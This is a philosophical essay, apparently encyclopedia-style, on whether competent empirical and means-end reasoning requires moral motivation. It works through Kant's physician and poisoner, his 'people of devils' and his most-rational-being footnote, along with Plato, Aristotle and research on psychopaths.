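# Whether competence in empirical reasoning requires moral motivation

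## What does it mean to say that good empirical reasoning requires moral motivation?

Moral philosophers have long disagreed about how morality and reason are connected. One question is whether someone with no disposition to act on moral principles can be fully competent at working out what causes what, and what would bring about a given result. Much of the discussion goes back to Immanuel Kant's *Groundwork for the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785), which argued that moral demands apply to every rational being, but also that a poisoner's instructions can serve their purpose as well as a physician's. Some later philosophers argued that a wicked person must be reasoning badly somewhere, while others thought a wicked person could reason clearly. Both camps have since argued over research on psychopaths, people who show little remorse or feeling for others.

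We can call the thesis that competence in empirical reasoning requires moral motivation the dependence claim. All of its terms need precise definitions, and "requires" is the hardest to define.

### Empirical reasoning, competence and moral motivation

Empirical reasoning is forming beliefs from experience about what is the case, what causes what, and which actions would achieve a given end. Suppose Anna has an infection, and it is a causal fact that a certain antibiotic kills the bacteria behind it. Then it follows that taking the antibiotic would cure her, which is an instrumental fact, or a fact about how to achieve an end.

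A fact about how to achieve an end does not settle whether the end is worth having. A pharmacist can know that the drug would cure Anna without caring whether she recovers. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Motivation* (2006) makes the same point about the belief that an antibiotic would cure an illness, which does not seem to motivate anyone by itself. The belief leads someone to take the antibiotic only if she also believes she is ill and either wants to be cured or thinks she ought to treat the illness.

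A person is competent at empirical reasoning if she reliably forms such beliefs and picks effective means. "Reliably" excludes the lucky guesser but allows for lapses, since a doctor who misreads a chart at the end of a long shift still has the ability to read charts. Smith (2013), in *A constitutivist theory of reasons*, suggests two questions for assessing an action that are also a good test of this competence. The first is whether the available evidence supports the beliefs behind the action. The second is whether the strength of the agent's desire for the means matches how much she wants the end and how likely she thinks the means are to bring it about. Neither question concerns the worth of the end, and Smith regards this as a serious problem for anyone who hopes to base morality on reason.

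Competence doesn't require omniscience either. In *Immorality and Irrationality*, Worsnip describes a diner who has no way of knowing that their fish contains salmonella. Eating the fish is a mistake in one sense, but nothing is wrong with the diner's reasoning.

Moral motivation is a standing disposition to act on moral principles because they are moral principles. It differs from moral knowledge. According to Kant, someone may fail to do a good act because he does not know that it is good, or because he knows this and still acts on contrary principles. Moral motivation also differs from good behavior, since a man who keeps his promises only so that people will keep lending him money has shown none of it. Because it is a disposition, other motives can sometimes outweigh it. One lie under pressure does not make a person an amoralist, the philosophers' term for someone who understands moral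 requirements but is not moved by them at all.

The phrase "because they are moral principles" has drawn an objection. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Michael Smith has argued that good people care directly about justice or their friends' welfare, and that caring only about doing the right thing, whatever it turns out to be, would be a kind of fetish. Sigrún Svavarsdóttir replies that a desire to be moral can guide someone's conduct without filling her thoughts, so that she often responds simply to another person's need for comfort. The definition of moral motivation should be read as Svavarsdóttir suggests. The sign of such motivation is that it follows judgment. When a morally motivated person becomes convinced that something she was inclined to do is wrong, she ordinarily becomes less inclined to do it.

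How tight that link is remains in dispute. Motivational internalists hold that sincerely judging an act to be right necessarily brings some motivation to do it, though depression or weakness of will may defeat the motivation on most versions of the view. Externalists think the link is contingent, however common it may be. (This kind of internalism is a different matter from internalism about reasons, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* warns; the latter connects the reasons a person has with what could motivate him.)

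Internalists usually say that an apparent amoralist has not mastered moral concepts or does not mean what he says, like a criminal who tells the judge that his deed was "wrong" in the hope of a lighter sentence. Even if they are right, this shows a defect in his moral judgments, not in his beliefs about antibiotics. The dependence claim follows from internalism only with a further premise, that nobody can reason competently about causes without also making sincere moral judgments. Internalists need not accept that premise, and any argument for the dependence claim would mostly consist of defending it.

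### Three readings of "requires"

The claim that good empirical reasoning requires moral motivation could be meant as a necessary truth or a contingent one, and as something we know by reflection or by observation. People who seem to disagree about it are sometimes discussing different things. Smith draws these distinctions in *Three Kinds of Moral Rationalism* for a related thesis, that moral facts entail reasons for action which are impartial and hold regardless of what the agent wants.

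On the strongest reading, the claim is conceptual, and a competent empirical reasoner without moral motivation is as inconceivable as a married bachelor. One coherent imagined case of such a reasoner would refute it. Externalists argue this way about the amoralist, who makes moral judgments without being motivated by them. They say that we can conceive of him, so he is not conceptually impossible. A defender of the dependence claim can reply, as internalists do, that a description may sound coherent and still hide a contradiction, but the defender then has to say where the contradiction is.

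The claim that competence in empirical reasoning requires moral motivation would be trivial if "competent" were defined to include moral motivation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports a similar complaint by Adina Roskies about internalists who restrict their thesis to "practically rational" people. She says the thesis is trivial if being practically rational just means desiring to act as one judges best. Competence therefore has to mean success in forming beliefs and choosing means, and any connection to morality has to be argued for.

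On the ideal reading, an ideally competent empirical reasoner would have moral motivation, though ordinary good reasoners may be amoral. Smith hopes to show something similar, that anyone who is able to respond rationally to his situation, and who uses that ability, would choose the moral course. He is a constitutivist, which means he tries to derive norms that bind every agent from what it is to be an agent. To refute a claim like this, a critic has to find a flaw in the account of the ideal, because any clever scoundrel offered as a counterexample may fall short of that ideal somewhere.

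On one such account, which Smith adapts from Bernard Williams, a fully rational agent has no false beliefs, has all the relevant true ones, and deliberates correctly. Smith adds that correct deliberation includes asking whether one's desires have a systematic justification. The philosopher Chris Zarpentine, who criticizes Smith's position, warns that the account is circular if the "relevant true beliefs" include beliefs about what a fully rational agent would want, since the account is meant to establish what such an agent would want.

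Using this ideal to support the dependence claim raises a second difficulty. Williams's first two conditions concern beliefs, and a perfect forecaster would satisfy them as far as causes and effects go. The further requirement to scrutinize desires is perhaps part of being an ideal agent, but defenders of the claim must show that it is part of being ideally good at empirical reasoning, which is much less obvious.

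On the human reading, the claim is a psychological one that can be tested by measuring performance: human beings who lack moral motivation reason worse about causes and means. Maibom (2005) defends something like this in *Moral unreason*. She argues that psychopaths have impaired practical reason, whereas many people consider them perfectly rational and attribute their immorality to a lack of guilt and empathy. Such a finding may not show that empirical reasoning depends on moral motivation, because practical reason covers more than empirical reasoning, and a single underlying condition might weaken both conscience and planning without either depending on the other. Even if people do reason worse without moral motivation, it need not be part of what it means to reason, just as sleep is not, although people reason badly without it.

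| Reading | What it amounts to | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| Conceptual | No competent reasoner without moral motivation is conceivable | A coherent imagined case of one |
| Ideal | An ideally competent reasoner would have moral motivation | A flaw in the account of the ideal |
| Human | Human beings who lack moral motivation in fact reason worse | Measured performance that is just as good |

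If the conceptual reading is true, the ideal reasoner has moral motivation, and every human being without it falls short of competence. Measured performance can therefore also count against the conceptual reading. A single person who reasons competently without moral motivation would refute it by showing that such a reasoner is conceivable, though a claim about how people without moral motivation reason on average could still be true. Measured performance cannot support the conceptual reading in the same way, because even very poor planning by psychopaths would not show that a good planner without a conscience is inconceivable.

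### Whether morality binds a person is another question

For the dependence claim to be true, a lack of conscience would have to damage someone's grasp of facts, such as what a drug does. Nobody disputes the converse, that acting well requires factual knowledge. A devoted father who gives his child the wrong drug does harm despite his moral motivation. Even Kant, who thought that the moral law does not come from experience, wrote that applying it requires judgment sharpened by experience.

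People also confuse the dependence claim with the authority claim, which is that moral requirements bind every rational agent, whatever that agent wants. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kant's Moral Philosophy* attributes the authority claim to Kant, who contrasted two kinds of command. A hypothetical imperative applies to someone only if he has a particular end, as in "if you want to heal, do this". The categorical imperative applies regardless of a person's ends, and requires people to act only on maxims that they can will as universal law. A maxim is the principle a person acts on. It states what he does, in what circumstances and for what end.

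One of Kant's examples shows the difference between the two claims. A man in need of money knows that he will not be able to repay a loan, and that nobody will lend to him unless he firmly promises to repay it by a set date. So far he has reasoned well about causes and means. His maxim would be to borrow when short of money and promise to repay, knowing that he never will. Kant then asks what would happen if everyone in need acted this way as a matter of natural law. Nobody would believe such promises, so the borrower's plan would be impossible.

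Kant's borrower has enough conscience to ask whether his false promise to repay is wrong. Suppose instead that he knows it is wrong, doesn't care, and makes it anyway. If Kant is right, the moral law still binds him. Yet he predicts what the lender will do as accurately as before. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that Kant's contradiction arises only when one combines the maxim with its universal version, and the borrower makes no prediction about a world in which everyone lies for money. He is dealing with a lender in this world, where promises mostly work. On the face of it, then, someone can know that a moral requirement binds him, ignore it, and still be right about every cause and effect that matters to him.

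Much of the confusion comes from the word "irrational". If Kant is right, every immoral act is irrational, which can easily sound like a claim that immoral people think badly in general. Worsnip distinguishes two meanings of the word. Structural irrationality is incoherence among one's own attitudes, such as holding inconsistent beliefs or not intending the means to one's ends. Substantive irrationality is a failure to respond correctly to one's reasons. He thinks gross immorality, except in cases of blameless ignorance, involves substantive irrationality but need not involve structural irrationality. On this view, the borrower disregards a weighty reason even though his beliefs and plans are fully coherent. He may also respond very well to reasons of another kind, namely the evidence about lenders.

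The label "moral rationalism" can also mislead. Worsnip finds philosophers using it for the view that moral requirements always give us reasons, the view that those reasons are decisive, a view about how we know moral truths, a view about the psychology of moral judgment, and the view about irrationality that interests him. A philosopher could accept all five and still reject the dependence claim.

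The same slide occurs in arguments about psychopaths, this time from facts about how people reason to a conclusion about what binds them. Coates (2017), in *Moral Rationalism and Psychopathy*, describes the inference that, since the evidence suggests that deficits of feeling rather than reasoning explain psychopaths' immoral behavior, moral norms are not norms of reason. Rationalists can reply that the deficits are rational ones after all or, as Coates prefers, that feelings play a part in responding to rational norms. Kennett (2006), in *Do psychopaths really threaten moral rationalism?*, likewise concludes that rationalist accounts of moral judgment are compatible with the evidence. The authority claim can be defended more simply, because a requirement can apply to someone who ignores it, as tax law applies to tax evaders. Competent amoralists would therefore be evidence against the dependence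 claim but would leave the authority claim largely unaffected.

Conversely, morality might have no more authority over an unwilling person than the rules of etiquette do, and psychologists might still find that people without a conscience are poor at judging consequences.

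## What does the case of the physician and the poisoner show?

Kant wrote in the *Groundwork for the Metaphysic of Morals* that intelligence and good judgment can do great harm in someone without a good will, and that a villain's coolness makes him far more dangerous. He later gave an example about knowledge in particular (volume 4, page 415 of the standard German edition).

Kant says in the *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* that every science has a practical part, made up of problems about how to reach some possible end and imperatives for reaching it. He calls these imperatives of skill, and they leave open whether the end is rational or good. A physician's precepts for making his patient healthy and a poisoner's precepts for ensuring death are, in the translation Lumen Learning uses, "of equal value in this respect", that each achieves its purpose perfectly.

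The words "in this respect" limit the equality of the two sets of precepts to how well they work. Kant thought that the moral law binds the poisoner too.

Kant goes on to say that parents can't know which ends a child will have in later life, so they have the child taught many skills that would serve all sorts of ends. He complains that they are so anxious about this that they usually neglect to form the child's judgment about which ends are worth having. A boy who learns chemistry could grow up to be either the physician or the poisoner.

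Skill also differs from prudence, which in Kant's narrow sense is skill in choosing the means to one's own greatest well-being. A poisoner who is right about every dose may still be wrong about what will make him happy, for example if the fortune he inherits brings him only anxiety and envy. Kant thought honest people face the same difficulty, because a person would have to be omniscient to know for certain what would make him happy. Like every imperative of skill, the precept about the fatal dose is hypothetical, so it no longer applies to the poisoner if he gives up his plan, even though the dose would still be fatal.

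### Willing the end and knowing the means

At 4:417 Kant asks how an imperative of skill can bind anyone, and he finds the answer easy. Whoever wills an end also wills the indispensable means in his power, so far as reason governs his conduct. Kant calls this analytic, meaning that the concept of the subject already contains the predicate, as the concept of a bachelor contains being unmarried. His reason is that to will an effect is to think of oneself as its cause, and therefore as using means.

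Finding out what the means are, however, takes synthetic propositions, which add something that the concept of the end does not contain. Kant's example is dividing a line into two equal parts. The idea of halving a line does not include drawing two intersecting arcs from its ends, so people have to learn this method from geometry. But once someone knows that it is the only sure method, it is analytic that if they fully will to halve the line, they also will to draw the arcs.

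We learn about doses from experience, unlike geometry, but both kinds of knowledge are theoretical. Kong (2012), in *The Normative Source of Kantian Hypothetical Imperatives*, collects the evidence that Kant held this view. In the *Critique of Practical Reason*, Kant says we use theoretical principles to estimate whether a person's will can bring about its object. In the *Critique of the Power of Judgment*, he adds that practical propositions of this sort only apply theoretical knowledge. Kong also points out that the analytic link between end and means holds whether the end is good or bad.

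The poisoner's reasoning therefore has two parts. He wills a death, and so wills whatever is necessary to cause it. He also believes that a certain dose would cause it, which is a belief about chemistry and the human body. Neither part seems to involve a moral principle, though Christine Korsgaard, a contemporary Kantian whom Kong criticizes, thinks the first does.

### One table, two uses

Suppose that a fictitious drug, ombrine, treats a fever that kills nobody. The pooled records of several hospitals list, for each dose, how many patients out of 100 recovered within a week and how many died.

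| Dose of ombrine (units) | Recovered, out of 100 | Died, out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 0 |
| 10 | 55 | 0 |
| 20 | 95 | 0 |
| 40 | 70 | 30 |
| 80 | 5 | 95 |
| 160 | 0 | 100 |

A physician and a poisoner consult a table of the number of recoveries and deaths at each dose of ombrine. The physician wants to cure, so looks for the dose with the most recoveries and gives 20 units. The poisoner wants to kill, so looks for the dose with the most deaths and gives 160. These numbers do not depend on who is reading the table.

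Each man also needs the figures the other relies on. The physician has to know that doubling the best dose kills 30 patients in 100, or he might try it in a stubborn case. The poisoner has to know that 20 units would probably cure his victim.

An error in the table would mislead both men. Suppose a clerk miscopies the row for 40 units as 97 recoveries and 3 deaths. The physician switches from 20 units to 40, because 97 is more than 95, and kills 30 patients in every 100. A poisoner who can hide only 40 units in a cup of wine puts his chance of success at 3 percent and gives up, when it is really 30 percent. Correcting the row would improve both men's reasoning, even though it would endanger the poisoner's intended victim.

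### Plato and Aristotle on skills that serve opposite ends

The idea is much older than Kant. In *Plato's Republic Book I, translated by Paul Shorey* (2023), Polemarchus defends the view that justice means benefiting friends and harming enemies. Socrates gets him to agree that, in matters of health, the physician is best able to do both. At 333e Socrates adds that whoever is best at guarding against a disease is also best at spreading it undetected. By the same reasoning, whoever is best at guarding money is also best at stealing it, so if justice is skill at guarding money, the just man is a kind of thief. Polemarchus then admits that he no longer knows what he meant.

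The case suggests that justice cannot be one more skill, because having a skill does not determine how someone will use it. The argument relies on the premise that the physician is also the best at spreading disease, which nobody in the conversation disputes.

Socrates later seems to point the other way when he argues that a physician in the precise sense is a healer, not a moneymaker, and seeks the patient's advantage rather than his own (341c–342e). He is taking up Thrasymachus's insistence on using words precisely, so that a man who makes a mistake about a patient is not, in making it, a physician. By Socrates's standard the poisoner is not a physician, but he can still read the table just as well. This is only a rule for when to call someone a physician. It would support the dependence claim only if we defined competence to include good ends, which would make the claim trivial. Even a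 physician in the precise sense doesn't need moral motivation, since he could seek his patients' health out of affection or love of his craft.

In Plato's *Hippias Minor*, Socrates asks Hippias whether people who err voluntarily are better or worse than people who err involuntarily. They agree that a runner who is slow on purpose is better than one who can't help it, as are a wrestler who lets himself be thrown and an archer who misses on purpose. At 375b (in the English translation on Perseus), they agree that a doctor who harms his patients' bodies voluntarily has the more scientific mind. If one doctor gives 160 units of ombrine by accident and another does so deliberately, both patients die, but only the second doctor relied on knowing what the dose would do.

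Socrates then suggests that justice is a power or a kind of knowledge, or both, and concludes that a person who does wrong voluntarily, "if there be such a man", would be the good man. Hippias cannot accept this, and Socrates says he can't either. In *Does the Good Man Do Injustice Voluntarily?*, Stefou defends the dialogue against the charge that it contradicts Socrates' principle that nobody errs on purpose. Stefou argues that the just man refuses to do injustice because he does not want to. If that is right, the just man and the poisoner may know the same things and differ in what they want.

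In *Metaphysics* Theta 2, Aristotle explains why one skill can serve opposite ends. Something hot can only heat, but the medical art can produce both health and disease. This is because it consists in a rational account of health, and the same account explains disease, which is the absence of health. He adds that the account applies to health in its own right and to disease only indirectly, by negation.

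Baker (2020) emphasizes this asymmetry in *Aristotle on the Nature and Politics of Medicine*. Drawing also on the *Eudemian Ethics*, he argues that for Aristotle, medicine is by its nature directed at health, so a doctor who uses it to cause disease acts contrary to its nature, even if the patient asked to be made ill. On this view, the poisoner misuses an art that the physician uses properly, a difference that Kant's comparison leaves out.

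As Baker himself says, someone can master the art of medicine without intending to heal, or even to use the art at all. He thinks a politician who followed Aristotle would therefore want something like the Hippocratic Oath, because people who care mainly about money can distort medical practice. An oath to heal would be pointless if medical knowledge were enough to make people keep it. Baker also cites Aristotle's remark that medicine is the cause of health but not of health's being good.

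If a doctor can use the same knowledge to heal or to harm, something else must determine which he does. Otherwise he would produce health and disease at once, which is impossible. In *Metaphysics* Theta 5, Aristotle says that desire or choice determines it. On the usual reading, medicine is itself a power to heal and to harm. *Rational Powers and Knowledge of Counterparts in Aristotle* (2026) argues instead that to exercise medical knowledge is only to contemplate the account of health or of disease, and that bringing either about requires other causes as well. On both readings, knowing how to cure does not by itself lead anyone to cure.

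Aristotle thought that some excellences of the intellect cannot serve bad ends. In *Nicomachean Ethics* VI.5 he contrasts craft with practical wisdom, which is excellence in deliberating about how to live. In a craft, someone who errs willingly is better than someone who errs unwillingly, but in practical wisdom, as in the moral virtues, he is worse. This lets Aristotle answer the puzzle in the *Hippias Minor*, because the comparison with runners and archers fails if justice is not a craft.

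In *Nicomachean Ethics* VI.12, Aristotle describes cleverness as the ability to find and take the steps to whatever goal one has set. It deserves praise if the goal is noble and is villainy if the goal is base. Practical wisdom requires virtue as well as cleverness, because vice gives people a false view of which goals to pursue. So Aristotle did think that one kind of good reasoning depends on good character, and a clever poisoner is not a counterexample because he lacks practical wisdom.

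Empirical reasoning, however, belongs with craft and cleverness. Anyone who uses Aristotle's argument to support the dependence claim must show that vice distorts beliefs about what causes what, such as the belief that 40 units of ombrine kill 30 people in 100, and not just beliefs about what is worth doing.

### From the precepts to the poisoner himself

Kant compared two sets of precepts, whereas the dependence claim is about the people who follow them. An argument from his example to the conclusion that competence does not require moral motivation needs several more steps:

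1. The standard of skill for reasoning about means is whether the means would bring about the end. The goodness of the end is not part of that standard.
2. A poisoner's reasoning about how to kill can meet the standard as fully as a physician's reasoning about how to cure.
3. So someone with a wicked end can reason competently about how to achieve it.
4. The poisoner has no moral motivation.
5. The poisoner's competence does not rest on other people's moral motivation either.
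6. The poisoner reasons competently about causes and means in general, and not only about poisons.
7. So competence in empirical reasoning does not require moral motivation.

The example supports the first three steps well. That is enough to refute the view that a bad purpose must spoil the reasoning that serves it. But someone could accept everything Kant wrote at 4:415 and still reject premise 4, 5 or 6.

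#### The poisoner may have a conscience

Premise 4 does not follow from the fact that the poisoner is a murderer. An heir who poisons his uncle to pay off his own debts may also return lost wallets, lie awake for a week before the murder and refuse to let a servant take the blame. Greed outweighs his moral motivation on one occasion, but he still has that motivation. Kant himself described human wrongdoing in much the same way, with the wrongdoer still aware of duty. In a passage that Kong quotes, he says that people feel their needs and inclinations as a powerful counterweight to the commands of duty, and then quibble with those commands until they suit their wishes.

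If we imagine the heir without a conscience, the dose of 160 units is still fatal and no step in his reasoning is missing, since none of the steps was about his scruples. This suggests that his reasoning did not depend on his conscience, but reasoning can depend on things that are not among its steps. Doing a calculation, for example, requires a blood supply to the brain, which is not a step in the calculation.

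Philosophers who think that reasoning itself commits people to morality can use this gap. Kong reads Korsgaard as one of them, holding that even hypothetical imperatives presuppose a kind of moral commitment. If she is right, the poisoner has such a commitment whether he admits it or not. She would still need to show that it gives him some motivation to act morally, because a person's actions can commit him to something that doesn't motivate him. Some of Kant's critics defend premise 4 differently, by describing a wicked person who has no scruples to outweigh and asking what mistake he has made.

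#### Other people may have done the honest work

The poisoner used a table compiled by hospital clerks. They counted the deaths at 40 and 80 units, including the embarrassing ones, and he benefited from their honesty. This doesn't show that he needs moral motivation himself. But it is compatible with a social version of the dependence claim, that a community cannot accumulate reliable knowledge unless enough of its members are honest on principle. People who argue that inquiry depends on trust defend this version, and they have to explain why fear of exposure would not keep the clerks honest just as well.

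#### He may be competent only about poisons

Someone can know all about ombrine and be very bad at judging people or planning for the next year. Premise 6 therefore generalizes broadly from one narrow example. Maibom's view that psychopaths have impaired practical reason would fit a man who carries out one scheme flawlessly but manages the rest of his life badly.

A successful poisoner needs some understanding of other people as well as knowledge of doses. He has to predict that his victim will accept the wine, that nobody else will taste it and that the coroner will blame a fever. Plato's expert at spreading disease also knew how to escape detection. The poisoner gets this understanding without wishing other people well. Some philosophers reply that such understanding is limited, because a person who does not share other people's moral concerns will misread what they do out of loyalty or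 guilt.

If the poisoner can lack moral motivation and still be fully competent about doses, then empirical reasoning as such does not require it. This reply therefore limits the dependence claim to certain subjects, most plausibly other people. The defender then has to explain why beliefs about people should differ in this way from beliefs about drugs, when a poisoner can test both by watching what happens.

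## What did Kant himself hold?

Kant never discussed the dependence claim under that name, but he came close to it several times between 1785 and 1797. He thought that a rational being could, for all we can tell, reason very well about means and have no moral motivation, but that no human being is like that.

### Cleverness without a good will

At 4:394 of the *Groundwork*, Kant admits that self-control and calm deliberation, which the ancients valued unconditionally, seem to be part of a person's inner worth. He replies to the ancients that coolness makes a villain more dangerous, but this is a good reply only if a wicked person can deliberate well. If wickedness ruined the villain's judgment, his coolness would be of little use to him, and others would have no special reason to fear it.

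But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that a good will is committed above all to doing what morality requires. Kant's villain may lack that commitment and still have some moral motivation, like the heir with a conscience, so his case does not by itself refute the claim that competence in empirical reasoning requires moral motivation.

Soon afterwards Kant argues that the proper function of reason is to produce a good will. If nature's only purpose for us were happiness, he says, instinct would have served it better, and people who have made the greatest use of reason often end up envying those who live closer to instinct. This argument doesn't support the dependence claim, because people can use a thing well for something other than its purpose.

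### Where rules of skill get their content

Kant's *Critique of Judgement* (1790, also translated as *Critique of the Power of Judgment*) distinguishes technically practical rules from morally practical ones. Technically practical rules are instructions for bringing something about, and Kant classes them as corollaries of theoretical philosophy, which here means our knowledge of nature (5:172). Morally practical rules rest on the concept of freedom and need their own branch of philosophy.

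In an earlier draft of the introduction, Kant illustrates this with a lever. If a mechanic wants to balance a weight of 100 pounds with a force of 10 pounds, he must make the arm on his side ten times as long as the other. This rule restates, for someone who wants the balance, the law that in equilibrium the lengths of the arms are inversely proportional to the force and the weight. Kant says such a rule differs from the theory in form but not in content. He also corrects the *Groundwork*, where he had called imperatives of skill "problematic" because they concern merely possible ends. He now finds the phrase "problematic imperative" contradictory and prefers "technical".

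Kant counts a great deal as technical. His examples in the published introduction include farming, housekeeping, statesmanship, the art of conversation, and restraining one's own emotions for the sake of happiness. He also includes prudence, here meaning skill in influencing other people and their wills. A poisoner's knowledge of how to get his uncle to accept a cup of wine therefore has the same standing as his knowledge of the dose. Kant's classification doesn't support the view that an amoral person could master dosing but not the skill of influencing people.

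Like the comparison of the physician's precepts with the poisoner's, however, the classification concerns rules and not the people who learn them.

### A people of devils

In *Toward Perpetual Peace* (1795), at 8:366, Kant wrote that even a people of devils could solve the problem of setting up a state, as long as they had understanding. Each devil needs general laws to survive but is secretly inclined to exempt himself from them. The task is to find a constitution under which their selfish aims hold one another in check, so that in public they behave as if they had no such aims. Kant added that solving the problem does not require anyone to become morally better.

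Suppose ten devils have ten coins each and need a sea wall. Every coin they spend on it prevents two coins' worth of damage, shared equally among the ten. A devil who contributes all his coins gets back only two coins' worth of protection from them, so he loses eight. Each devil therefore keeps his ten coins, though each would have had the equivalent of twenty if all had contributed. The devils can solve this with a fine of nine coins for not contributing, because withholding then saves eight coins and costs nine. Each would vote for the fine because it leaves him with the equivalent of twenty coins instead of ten. A devil can even collect the fine, provided he keeps the money, because he will then refuse any bribe below nine coins, and withholding is worthwhile only if the bribe is below eight.

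The devils get this far by arithmetic and by predicting what other devils will do. Kant does not say outright that they have no moral feeling, but the solution does not rely on their having any.

### The most rational being in the world

Kant addresses the matter most directly in *Religion within the Limits of Reason Alone* (1793). At 6:26–28 he divides the original predisposition to good in human nature into three parts he calls animality, humanity and personality. He uses the last two words in special senses. "Humanity" does not mean kindness, and "personality" means having respect for the moral law, as Jonathan Bennett explains in the glossary to his translation, *Religion within the Limits of Bare Reason* (2013).

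| Predisposition | What it includes | Part played by reason | Vices people can graft onto it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Animality | Drives to survive, to have and care for children, and to live with others | None | Gluttony, drunkenness, lust, lawlessness |
| Humanity | Self-love that compares one's own lot with other people's | Reason serves other incentives | Envy, ingratitude, spite |
| Personality | Capacity for respect for the moral law as a sufficient incentive | Reason itself gives unconditional laws | None |

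According to Kant, humanity needs reason because people judge themselves happy or unhappy only by comparison with others. At first they want equality, but then they worry that others will get ahead of them, and they gradually come to want superiority. He thinks nature intended this rivalry as a spur to culture.

In a footnote to his definition of personality, Kant says it does not follow from a being's having enough reason to plan and compete that it can also respect the moral law, "at least, not so far as we can see". Its reason, he says, may be unable to move it to act merely by showing that its maxim is fit to be a universal law.

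He then describes "the most rational mortal being in the world". (The German for "mortal being in the world" is *Weltwesen*, literally "world-being", and Kant's point is not about mortality. Bennett leaves the word untranslated because he was unsure what Kant meant by it.) This being might still need incentives, meaning whatever moves someone to act, that come from objects of desire. It might reflect in the most rational way about the greatest sum of its incentives and the means to the end they determine, yet never suspect that there could be a moral law that commands absolutely and is itself the highest incentive.

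Such a being might find itself in the position of Kant's borrower, who can get money only by promising to repay it. It would estimate how likely the lender is to sue, what a ruined reputation would cost next year and what the money would buy today. If it expected to lose more than it gained by lying, it would tell the truth. It would never ask, as the borrower does, what would happen if everyone acted on the same maxim.

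Unlike the passages about the villain and the devils, this footnote describes a reasoner with no moral motivation at all, who thinks about means as well as any being in the world could. It therefore counts against both the conceptual and the ideal readings of the dependence claim. Kant says only that such a being "might" exist and that we cannot see how to get from reason to moral motivation, so the description could still contain a contradiction he overlooked. But he did not think better reasoning would supply the missing motivation. He says that if we did not find the moral law within ourselves, no amount of reasoning would enable us to invent it or to win our will over to it.

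This being makes no moral judgments at all, so it isn't an amoralist in the usual sense and doesn't help externalists. That makes no difference to the dependence claim, because someone who has never thought of morality lacks moral motivation, as does someone who ignores it.

### Was the footnote a mistake?

Some of Kant's interpreters wish he had not written the footnote, and critics have called it his worst mistake. *Reconsidering RGV, AA 06:26n and the meaning of 'Humanity'* (2013) sets out their argument, mainly as Allen Wood gives it. They take "humanity" to mean the capacity to set ends and organize them, as it does in some of Kant's other works. Organizing ends requires comparing their value, which requires awareness of standards of value. If Kant is right that morality is the foundation of all such standards, any being with humanity must be able to respond to morality. On this view,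 the footnote was a needless concession and conflicts with the argument in the third chapter of the *Groundwork* that a free will is subject to the moral law.

*Reconsidering RGV, AA 06:26n and the meaning of 'Humanity'* defends the footnote by arguing that Kant used "humanity" in different senses. In the *Metaphysics of Morals* it is the power to set ends, but in *Religion* its root is a kind of reason that only serves other incentives. A being with only this kind of reason would find means to ends that its desires supplied. It would not set ends in Kant's sense, so it would have neither freedom nor what he calls a will. On this reading, the footnote is consistent with the *Groundwork*, and Kant is also warning about the limits of our knowledge. We have to think of ourselves as free, but it is logically possible that we are beings of this sort.

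This defense fits the text of *Religion* better than the charge of a blunder does, although the being in the footnote also works out which end would satisfy the greatest sum of its incentives, which looks rather like organizing one's ends. But the step from organizing ends to morality is weak, because a being could rank its desires by their strength without consulting any standard of what is worth wanting. A hungry and tired dog in effect does this when it eats before it sleeps.

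The dispute has little bearing on the dependence claim, because Wood's argument is about what it takes to set ends, whereas the dependence claim is about forming beliefs and finding effective means. Even if *Reconsidering RGV* is right and the calculating being has no will in Kant's sense, it can still work out which dose is fatal.

### No human being is like this

Kant saw people very differently. In the third chapter of the *Groundwork* (4:454), he says that even the worst scoundrel, if he is accustomed to using his reason, wishes he were better when shown examples of honesty, sympathy and perseverance in good maxims. His inclinations keep him from becoming better, and he wishes he were free of them.

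Kant sounds most like a supporter of the dependence claim in this passage, because he includes the condition that the scoundrel is used to using his reason. The condition implies that a human being who never felt such a wish would not be a practiced reasoner. But Kant does not say that the scoundrel needs the wish in order to reason. He thinks that reason both finds means for human beings and makes them aware of the moral law, so a person who is used to reasoning will know something of both. Even if every practiced reasoner has the wish, it does not follow that reasoning depends on it.

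In the *Critique of Practical Reason* (1788), at 5:30, Kant gives an example of how he thinks people become aware of the moral law. A man says that he cannot resist his lust. Kant asks whether he would still give in to it if he would be hanged immediately afterward on a gallows in front of the house. He would obviously control himself. Kant then asks what the man would do if his prince threatened him with the same gallows unless he gave false testimony against an honorable man. The man may not dare to say what he would do, but he has to admit that he could refuse.

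The calculating being of the footnote would behave like this man in the first case, because it only has to compare a brief pleasure with its own death. But if the prince threatened it, it would lie at once unless it happened to want something more than it wanted to live, and it would not understand why the man hesitates.

Kant uses a similar case in *Religion*, quoting a line of Latin verse about Phalaris, a tyrant said to have roasted his victims inside a bronze bull. Kant says that all people must admit they don't know whether their resolve would hold if the tyrant ordered them to lie. But he says they also know that they ought to hold firm, and rightly conclude from this that they can.

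In the *Metaphysics of Morals* (1797, 6:400), Kant says that no human being is entirely without moral feeling, the capacity to feel pleasure or displeasure at the thought that an action agrees or conflicts with duty. He also says that when people say a man has no conscience, they mean that he pays no attention to it. Kant had already said in *Religion* that we have never been able to lose our respect for the moral law as an incentive, and that if we could lose it, we could never get it back.

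These are sweeping claims about human psychology, and Kant supports them mostly by asking readers what they would say in imagined cases. If a man denied having any moral feeling, Kant could reply that the man merely ignores it, but then it is hard to see what observation would count against Kant's claims. If someone were sincerely indifferent to the prince's demand, that would be at least some evidence that Kant was wrong.

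### Putting self-love first

If everyone has moral motivation, Kant needs to explain how anyone can be wicked. He could have said that wicked people have lost the motive that good people have. Instead he says in *Religion* that they have the same motives in a different order. (The German noun *Böse*, which translators render as "evil", means merely something bad, according to Bennett's glossary, and Kant applies the idea to ordinary people.)

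Kant begins with the premise that an incentive can determine someone's will only if he adopts it into his maxim. Human beings cannot help adopting two incentives, respect for the moral law and self-love. Since good and evil people adopt both, they must differ in which one they make the condition of the other. A good person pursues his own happiness only if the law permits it, while an evil person obeys the law only if he doesn't have to give up too much happiness.

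Two shopkeepers may therefore behave alike for years. Both give the correct change, one because it would be wrong to cheat and the other because honest shops keep their customers. One day a stranger about to leave the country overpays each of them by fifty coins without noticing. The first calls him back, and the second keeps the money. The second shopkeeper had reversed the order of his incentives long before that day, although nobody could have known it from his conduct. Kant similarly observes that a person may adopt truthfulness as a principle to spare himself the anxiety of keeping his lies consistent.

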